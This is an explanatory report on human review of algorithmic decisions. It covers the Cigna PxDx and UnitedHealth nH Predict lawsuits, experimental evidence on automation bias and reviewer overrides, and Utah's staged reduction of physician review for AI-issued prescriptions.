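In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the California case. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide how long the doctors had spent on each request. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he held that Cigna could not interpret its promise of a decision by a medical director as letting software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even if the plan gave Cigna wide latitude to interpret its own terms. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the software.

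The patients did worse when they argued that Cigna should have paid for their tests. Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the tests. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna gave evidence that it had never sent them the letter that follows a PxDx refusal. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so Cigna could lose even if it was right to refuse every test.

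By August 2026 only two of the named patients remained in the case. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Both sides expect to file arguments and expert reports on that request until March 2027, and the court has scheduled trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

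### nH Predict and the target for staff

Whereas PxDx dealt with bills for tests already done, nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, concerns care that patients are still receiving. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, for example in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth has used it in Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

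*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, for whom the lawsuit is named. Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

The newsletter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If a target like this applies to a care coordinator's total, it leaves her almost no discretion. Suppose she has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, so that her margin is four days out of 400. If one patient needs an extra week, she misses the target unless another goes home early.

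UnitedHealth mainly responds that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the refusal but denies nearly all of the main allegations. It also points out that the court has not certified a class.

Judge John Tunheim had earlier dismissed several of the families' state-law claims because federal law displaces them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the patients can sue over a promise that a person would decide.

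In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers performance reviews and pay for staff, including medical directors, who make recommendations about patients' care. Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the source code or the data. That limit seems sensible, because the code might explain why the software predicted 19 days, but the pay and performance records are better evidence of whether a doctor felt free to allow 25.

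Elkins cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but other changes naviHealth made could have caused some or all of it.

In September 2026 Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit, although the families objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), also gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

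### What successful appeals prove

The best-known allegation in the nH Predict lawsuit is that the tool has a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. The families also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so the figure leaves out almost all refusals.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 90 of them win. Nobody has re-examined the other 900 refusals, so judging by the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all 900 were correct, to 99 per cent, if all 900 were wrong.

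The true rate depends partly on who appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the remaining refusals more often correct. But many patients also give up because they are ill, don't know how to appeal, or think the bill is too small to justify the effort. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Van Terheyden, who persisted through two rounds, was a doctor. A regulator could narrow the range by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the refusals nobody appealed, the same way the courier company could check its reviewer.

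Federal figures are more informative because more people appealed. The inspector general of the US health department examined how 19 organisations that run Medicare Advantage plans handled requests to enter a nursing facility in June 2024. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the organisations refused 12 per cent of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. The insurers therefore reversed about 17 per cent of all their refusals. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and raised concerns about the refusals nobody had appealed.

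Even the 17 per cent does not measure careless decisions, because an appeal may include medical records that the first reviewer never received. An insurer may also give way because defending a refusal costs more than paying the claim, in which case the reversal would be weaker evidence that the first decision was wrong.

naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent at insurers that processed requests themselves. On appeal, insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals, according to AHA, the American Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in getting such care approved. These figures concern admission to a facility, whereas the Minnesota lawsuit is mainly about when coverage should end. They are therefore evidence about naviHealth's refusals in general, and only indirect evidence about nH Predict.

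### What the rules ask of the clinician

Under the California provision in the Cigna case, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The provision does not specify what that person must read. Drozd also held that federal law on employee benefit plans does not displace the provision, because the provision regulates insurance.

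California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on the ground of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who only compares two codes with a list would struggle to show that she had done this.

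Medicare Advantage insurers have had a similar federal duty since January 2024, too late to apply to Lokken. They must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. Federal guidance from February 2024 allows software to predict how long a patient will need care, but an insurer may not end the care based on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

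Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval in advance. In 2023 it carried out fewer than 400,000 such reviews, compared with nearly 50 million at Medicare Advantage insurers, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot pays technology companies to use AI to help screen requests for certain services, including skin substitutes and some knee operations.

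Under WISeR, only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, so the clinician works for a business that can gain from refusals. None of these rules requires that a clinician make the decision to approve care, and none sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload.

### Who answers for the signature

Cigna's medical directors had the competence and formal authority that European regulators look for in a human reviewer. But they signed denials without the patient's file, in a process their employer had designed not to require it. A doctor who insisted on reading each file would have had a scorecard showing that she handled only a tiny fraction as many cases as her colleagues.

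Van Terheyden's refusal letter carried a doctor's name, but that did not make her answerable to him. She had no duty to discuss the case with him, and someone else handled his appeal. In Bovens's terms, the letter identified an actor but did not bring her before a forum. A state medical board could in principle be that forum, but states differ on whether reviewing insurance claims counts as practising medicine. Even a strict board would be judging a doctor who had neither written the list nor chosen the caseload.

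Requiring a doctor to sign denials has still had some effect. Insurers need doctors who are willing to sign, and doctors have a reason to refuse because they could lose their licences. More importantly, the promise that a doctor would decide gave patients in California and Minnesota a legal claim against the companies, which do control the workload. Drozd also let some of the Cigna patients rely on California's rule about who may refuse care, which applies whatever the plan documents promise. Insurers could remove the promise from their documents, so the statutory duties matter more in the long run.

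Those duties would be easier to enforce if insurers had to record which documents each clinician opened and disclose how many cases each clinician handled. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, told ProPublica that manual reviews would require hiring many more medical directors and raise the cost of medicine. This is true if the insurer keeps refusing as many claims. But Cigna used to pay for cheap tests, and if it had to read each file, paying would again be cheaper whenever a review costs more than the test. Insurers would then pay for some unnecessary tests, and premiums might rise slightly.

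## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct algorithms

Cigna's doctors had little chance of correcting PxDx because they signed its refusals without opening the files. Rules on human review are based on the assumption that a reviewer who examines a case will catch the software's mistakes and leave its correct results alone. Researchers have tested this assumption on crowd workers, civil servants, bank staff, child-protection workers and a court official who sets bail.

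### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether people qualify for a benefit, and gets 900 right. A reviewer looks at every case and may reverse the result. She reverses 30 per cent of the 100 wrong results, which corrects 30 errors, and 5 per cent of the 900 right ones, which introduces 45. She is six times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a right one, so her judgement is better than chance. But only 885 results are now right, 15 fewer than without her review.

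The general condition is short. Call the algorithm's accuracy a, the reviewer's override rate on wrong results w and her override rate on right results r. She improves the results only if she fixes more than she spoils:

(1 − a) × w > a × r, which means w / r > a / (1 − a)

At 90 per cent accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one. This condition becomes harder to meet as the algorithm's accuracy rises.

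| Accuracy of the algorithm | w must exceed r by a factor of | Rate of catching mistakes needed if r is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible |

In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right for her to help. In the example, only 30 of her 75 overrides were right. An agency can therefore check whether its reviewers help, even if it does not know the algorithm's overall accuracy, by having someone decide a random sample of the overridden cases afresh.

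This counts every mistake equally, which the law often does not. If her 30 corrections all went to people wrongly refused a benefit, and her 45 new mistakes were all payments to people who did not qualify, an agency that considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment would still want to keep her.

The reviewer also doesn't need to see every case. Suppose the algorithm is right in 780 of 800 easy cases but only 120 of 200 hard ones, for a total of 900. If she reviews only the hard cases, with the same override rates, she corrects 24 of the 80 errors and spoils 6 of the 120 correct decisions, so the total rises to 918. The hard cases are difficult to find, however. Software can often report which results are near the cut-off, but a false entry in someone's file can produce a score far from it. Appeals reveal some of these cases, because the person concerned may know that the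 entry is false.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

A reviewer with automation bias can make two kinds of mistake. She may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it (an omission error), or act on a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it (a commission error). In the extreme case she accepts every recommendation, so w and r are both zero. The 1,000 cases then end with 900 right results, the same number as without her, but a person has now approved each decision.

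Much of the early research concerned pilots and operators of industrial plants. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. She also noted that if an organisation uses a computer because it decides better than people do, the person supervising it has no obvious way to tell which of its decisions to reject. Later experiments found that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so they tend to catch a smaller share of its mistakes. But when mistakes are rarer, reviewers need to be better at telling them from correct decisions for their corrections to do more good than harm.

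The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop following it even when it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks whose answers can be checked, such as diagnosing a fault, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do. An agency that checks a claimant's wages and a court that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime may therefore need to guard against different failures.

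Reviewers can also show selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits their prejudices and discounting it when it does not. A series of experiments in the Netherlands tested for this bias and for greater deference to algorithms than to human experts. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They did not defer more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, however, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

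The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who showed neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show how long such an effect would last.

There is evidence of similar behaviour outside the laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more closely. Judges also used their discretion, which is supposed to soften harsh scores, to override low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

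### Crowd workers and risk scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, computer scientists then at Harvard, ran several experiments on risk scores with people recruited online. They started from the premise that judges, not risk scores, make the decisions in American courts, so a score's accuracy matters less than what judges do with it.

In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, participants read short descriptions of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to fail to appear in court or be arrested if released. Some also saw the prediction of a model trained on past cases. The researchers paid participants more for accurate estimates. Those who saw the model's predictions did better than those who did not, but worse than the model alone. They could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own. The predictions also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered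 them more for white ones, so people could treat two defendants differently even when the model treated them alike.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting and structuring an algorithm's advice on loans and pretrial release. Some improved participants' predictions, but none led participants to rely more on the model when it was accurate and less when it was not, which is the ability a reviewer needs most.

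Green and Chen's next experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), separated predictions from decisions. In it, 2,140 lay participants acted as judges deciding on release or as officials deciding on government loans. Both jobs involve weighing risk against other concerns, such as the defendant's liberty or the applicant's need for a new roof. The algorithm's risk scores improved participants' predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. This change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent in the bail task and reduced the aid granted by 8.3 per cent in the loan task.

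Showing people a risk score can make them give more weight to risk, which is a different problem from automation bias. A participant can doubt a score, adjust it sensibly and still refuse a loan she would otherwise have granted, because the risk seems more important when it has a number and the need does not. When a legislature asks officials to balance several aims, a score for one of them may shift the balance without a vote.

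### Bail decisions in Dane County

The best test in a real court, rather than with crowd workers, comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. A court official there, called a commissioner, sees people soon after their arrest and can release them on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or require them to deposit money first (cash bail).

The county introduced the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each on a scale of one to six. It also flags people with a higher risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the hearings, and the commissioner and the lawyers saw the assessment only in those.

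An algorithm's recommendation can sway an official in a close case. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one from a violent fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", so the man got a signature bond.

Across all the hearings, the effect was modest. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that people rated five out of six for new crime got a signature bond in 45 per cent of cases when the commissioner saw the assessment and in 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But 28 per cent of people whose commissioner saw the assessment committed a new offence before their cases ended, compared with 27 per cent of those whose commissioner did not,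 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

To find out whether the decisions got better, researchers have to solve the selective labels problem. If the commissioner requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a signature bond, so nobody knows whether the bail was necessary. Randomisation offers a way round this.

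| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |
| Signature bond | 700 | 680 |
| Arrested again after a signature bond | 140 | 130 |

In each group, some number of people, N, would be arrested again if everyone got a signature bond. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned at random. The commissioner required cash bail from N − 140 of these people without the score and from N − 130 with it, an increase of ten. Cash bail rose by 20 in total, so the other ten were people who would not have been arrested again. The score therefore prevented ten mistaken signature bonds and caused ten mistaken requirements of cash bail. These changes do not depend on N, but the total number of mistakes in each group does, so that total remains unknown.

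*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data and found that the score did not significantly improve the commissioner's decisions. The commissioner often overrode the recommendations. According to counts in the 2024 preprint, the commissioner set a signature bond in 162 of the 335 cases (48 per cent) where the assessment recommended cash bail. In hearings without the assessment, the commissioner did so in 57 per cent of the cases where the formula would have recommended cash bail, so the recommendations had some influence.

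The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. It would have required cash bail from significantly more people who did not need it, especially among non-white arrestees, so the commissioner's leniency was doing some good. The commissioner's unaided decisions were preferable to the formula's if one considers needless cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Below that figure, the researchers could not tell which decisions were better, and they did not find the formula's decisions preferable at any point in the wide range they tested.

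They also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide each case. Like the formula, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioner. This is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable. The comparison was also unequal, because the commissioner heard the lawyers and saw the defendant, while the model received a dozen facts.

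Griffin and colleagues give two likely reasons why the assessment made no difference to outcomes. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the scores gave the commissioner little useful information. And by their estimate, bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of the people arrested. The rest would have behaved the same whatever the commissioner decided, so a reviewer could do little to improve outcomes.

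### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from an accident at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers at the hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family, for the risk that the child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the risk of removal scores 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close it.

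After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data. Database queries sometimes returned zero, so a parent's criminal record or earlier contact with the agency could be left out of the calculation. Most of these scores were only slightly off, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their sample contained 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding cases in which the workers had no real choice.

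The workers had not ignored the tool, since they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that it would have marked as mandatory before the launch and 71 per cent afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30 per cent of the others, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. When social workers visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in the same range. The workers had therefore noticed real problems and not merely reproduced the scores that a correct formula would have given.

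The reviewers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those marked only because of the fault. This means they overrode 43 per cent of the false marks, but also roughly 30 per cent of the justified ones. By the arithmetic above, with a ratio of about 1.5 between these rates, their overrides would improve on the tool only if its marks were right less than 60 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since even a correct score can be wrong about a child, and the county never expected workers to follow the score in every case. Still, the reviewers look much worse when judged only on the mandatory marks than when judged on the underestimated scores.

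The workers did so well with the low scores because they had information the formula lacked. They heard the call and could look up the family's records in the original system, which still held the missing history. Most of them had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect it may even have helped that the tool displayed no inputs or reasons. If it had listed "previous referrals: 0", workers might have spotted the mistake, or they might have trusted the list and not opened the records.

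The study is limited because the faulty scores were not randomly assigned and the researchers could not test their explanations separately. Virginia Eubanks, who studied the same hotline for her book *Automating Inequality* (2017), reports that workers were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match the model's. Both accounts may be true, because a worker can lean towards the score in doubtful cases and still reject it when the caller describes something alarming.

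Judges in Maryland faced a similar situation with sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too severe, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences. Reviewers in both places caught some errors and missed others, which an average over all errors would hide.

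### Results across many experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse in tasks that involved making a decision and better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

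The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The override arithmetic helps explain this. People who are better than the AI at a task can often tell when it is wrong, while people who are worse at it change many correct results for each error they fix. The probation officers Huq cites, whose overrides made a risk tool's predictions worse, seem to belong to the second group.

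These averages are a poor guide for any single agency. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's language models, and use material ranging from medical images to fake hotel reviews. They also measure only accuracy, while a statute may require a human decision for other reasons, such as giving the affected person a hearing.

Lawmakers especially hope that human oversight will prevent discrimination, and the European Union's AI Act relies on oversight for high-risk systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of two AI systems, an ordinary one that discriminated and one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the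 discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The result is discouraging because the participants do such work for a living. It is also unsurprising, since discrimination is a pattern across many files. A reviewer who sees one rejected woman with a mediocre record cannot know that the software accepted men with the same record. An auditor with all the files could quickly find this out, which supports Huq's view that auditors should test the system as a whole.

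Language models give more fluent advice, but people still have difficulty using it well. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh of Stanford, 50 doctors worked through written descriptions of patients, half of them with access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 92 per cent, so the doctors who had access to it must have missed much of what it could offer, either because they didn't ask or because they rejected its answers. Everything relevant was in the written descriptions, so the doctors had no extra information of the kind that helped the call screeners in Allegheny County.

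### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments gave the reviewer the same facts as the algorithm and asked for a second opinion. An official at work can also call a former employer, ask a driver about a closed bridge, or notice that one file combines two people with the same name. Laboratory results therefore probably understate what reviewers can do when they have the time and means to find new information.

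These experiments probably overstate how well reviewers correct algorithms under pressure. Green and Chen's participants earned more if they were accurate, whereas Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they worked. No participant had a manager who would ask why she had cleared someone, and none had reviewed files all week. An hour-long session also cannot show how skills fade. The Allegheny workers knew how to judge a call without a score, but colleagues who join the hotline now have never had to. Nobody knows yet whether these newer workers will catch the next fault, a question De-Arteaga and colleagues raise.

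Laboratory participants can also learn from mistakes that officials never see. If a commissioner releases someone who is arrested again, the case comes back to court, but nothing reveals the mistake of demanding cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble. Officials who learn only from the first kind of error will become more cautious over the years, which makes them unlikely to overrule a score that supports detention.

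The older research found that people show less automation bias when they expect to justify their decisions to someone else, and this finding does carry over to institutions. Such an expectation is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, which suggests that a tribunal that questions reviewers may also improve the reviews it never sees. For the same reason, experiments may make reviewers look better than they are, since participants know that a researcher is watching.

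An agency could settle many of these doubts about its own staff. It could randomly assign files to reviewers who have either 30 minutes or five minutes for each, then compare how many planted errors each group catches and how many correct results each group wrongly changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it would be unethical to show child-protection workers wrong scores on purpose, and the same objection applies to any file that affects a real person's safety or income. But an agency can plant errors in closed cases, and it can vary the time per file without misleading anyone. Researchers tested Dane County's score in real hearings for two and a half years and reported that the trial harmed nobody.

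## Utah's AI prescriptions and the staged withdrawal of human review

In the Dane County trial, a commissioner decided every case, with or without the score. Utah is testing whether it can gradually withdraw human review of prescriptions written by an AI system. Physicians check every prescription at first, then fewer if the results are good enough. Many of the insurers and platforms accused of removing human review insisted that they had kept it, whereas Utah publishes its schedule for reducing it, so anyone can work out how much evidence each step can provide.

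### Setting a rule aside

Normally only doctors and some other licensed clinicians may prescribe drugs. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", under which the state stops enforcing certain rules against one company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the relevant profession must also sign. An agreement covers one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of 12 months each. The office can end it at any time for any reason.

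Zach Boyd, the office's director, calls the result a "temporary custom regulated environment" in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Applicants argue that legislators probably never meant an old rule to block the new technology. Unlike Robodebt, these pilots have a basis in statute, but the legislature approved only the power to waive rules. Officials choose which rules to waive and for whom.

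### Renewals before new prescriptions

The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, whose AI system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. It can extend a prescription that a clinician has already written by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or handle controlled substances. About 190 drugs were eligible at first. Physicians initially review each renewal. Later the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check a random sample of about 10 per cent.

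The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees the state's doctors, complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Its members wanted the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription can involve adjusting the dose and checking for side effects or new drug interactions. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message to members had been "no, you don't have a say in it".

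The state replied a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This addressed the board's worry about the present but not about what would happen once that review stopped. The state kept the pilot and later removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

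It also tightened the condition for reducing review. Originally, Doctronic could move to the next stage after 250 renewals in total, little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. Now each group of drugs needs 250 renewals of its own, and the office must still approve the move.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing about 720 and referred the other 280 to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. Without review, those roughly 65 renewals would have gone to a pharmacist. Many were probably harmless, but a physician would not have approved them yet. The physicians also thought that about 87 of the 280 referrals were unnecessary, an error that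 takes up their time but is safer than recommending a renewal too soon.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start treatment. Nolla Health's app is open to adults with mild to moderate acne and costs $4.99 a month, plus the price of the medicine. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients verify their identity, give informed consent, answer health questions and scan their face from five angles. The software then scores the acne and picks a treatment from a list of eight creams, gels and other topical products.

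Certain answers trigger a "hard stop", which blocks the prescription or sends the case to a physician. For example, the app must stop if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It is not allowed to prescribe pills.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it goes out |
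| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews at least 10 per cent of cases each month, plus any with a reported side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious side effects and written approval from the state. If a serious side effect occurs later, every case goes back to advance review.

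The agreement target is an imprecise test with only 100 cases. If physicians would agree with the system 90 per cent of the time, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If they would agree 95 per cent of the time, it would fail more than a third of the time. Disagreement also does not always mean error, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. To account for this, the state can use the two reviewers to compare how often the software disagrees with a physician with how often the physicians disagree with each other.

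### What a clean record proves

Suppose a share p of the system's decisions are harmful. The chance that n cases contain no harmful decision is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 3 per cent of cases were harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful cases in the first 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. If the first 100 cases go well, the state can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

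| Cases without a harmful error | Highest rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Nolla estimates that 100,000 people in Utah have acne at any one time. If all of them used the app, a rate of 3 per cent would mean 3,000 harmful prescriptions, and 0.6 per cent would mean 600. A clean record doesn't rule out the higher rate, but the true rate may well be zero.

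The calculation treats 100 patients as 100 separate tests, but software often repeats a mistake for everyone with the same feature. It might misread photographs of dark skin, for example. If only five of the first 100 patients have dark skin, the software could make no mistakes with those five and still have an error rate of 45 per cent among such patients overall. The same problem affects hard stops. If only ten early patients have a reason to be blocked, the software could catch all ten and still miss a quarter of such people overall. Nolla could test this better with thousands of invented patients, at no risk to anyone. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's medical adviser, the company tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch.

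The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful error. If she recognises only half, 500 cases with no harmful errors found are compatible with a rate of up to 1.2 per cent, not 0.6. Reviewers who see the software's answer first tend to agree with it. The state could reduce this problem by having one of the two physicians choose a treatment before seeing the software's choice. Some errors also cannot be detected from the file. If a patient forgets to mention another medicine, both physicians read the same incomplete form.

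Combining results from the stages makes sense only if the software stays the same. If Nolla updates its model after the 100th patient, the 500 cases test two different systems.

### The patient nobody sampled

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, but in the second, the physician finds it up to a week later. At the second stage's maximum pace of about 50 patients a week, a repeated mistake could reach dozens of people before anyone saw it. All of them would still get a correction, and a patient can usually stop using a cream without lasting harm. The delay would matter more with a drug that causes harm within a day.

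The third stage works differently, because the physician no longer checks each patient's treatment. She estimates how often the system goes wrong. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions in a month, 1 per cent of its decisions are wrong and a physician reviews 20. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong decision is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The monthly report would therefore show no errors more than four times out of five. The state would need about 300 sampled cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such error. At 20 a month, that would take 15 months, longer than the agreement lasts. After the two earlier stages, at most about nine months would remain, enough for 180 sampled cases. Even if all 180 were clean, an error rate of 1.7 per cent would still be plausible, so the third stage would provide weaker evidence of safety than the 500 cases before it. The sample would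 be large enough to detect such errors reliably only if the service grew. With 3,000 patients a month, a 10 per cent sample would be 300 cases.

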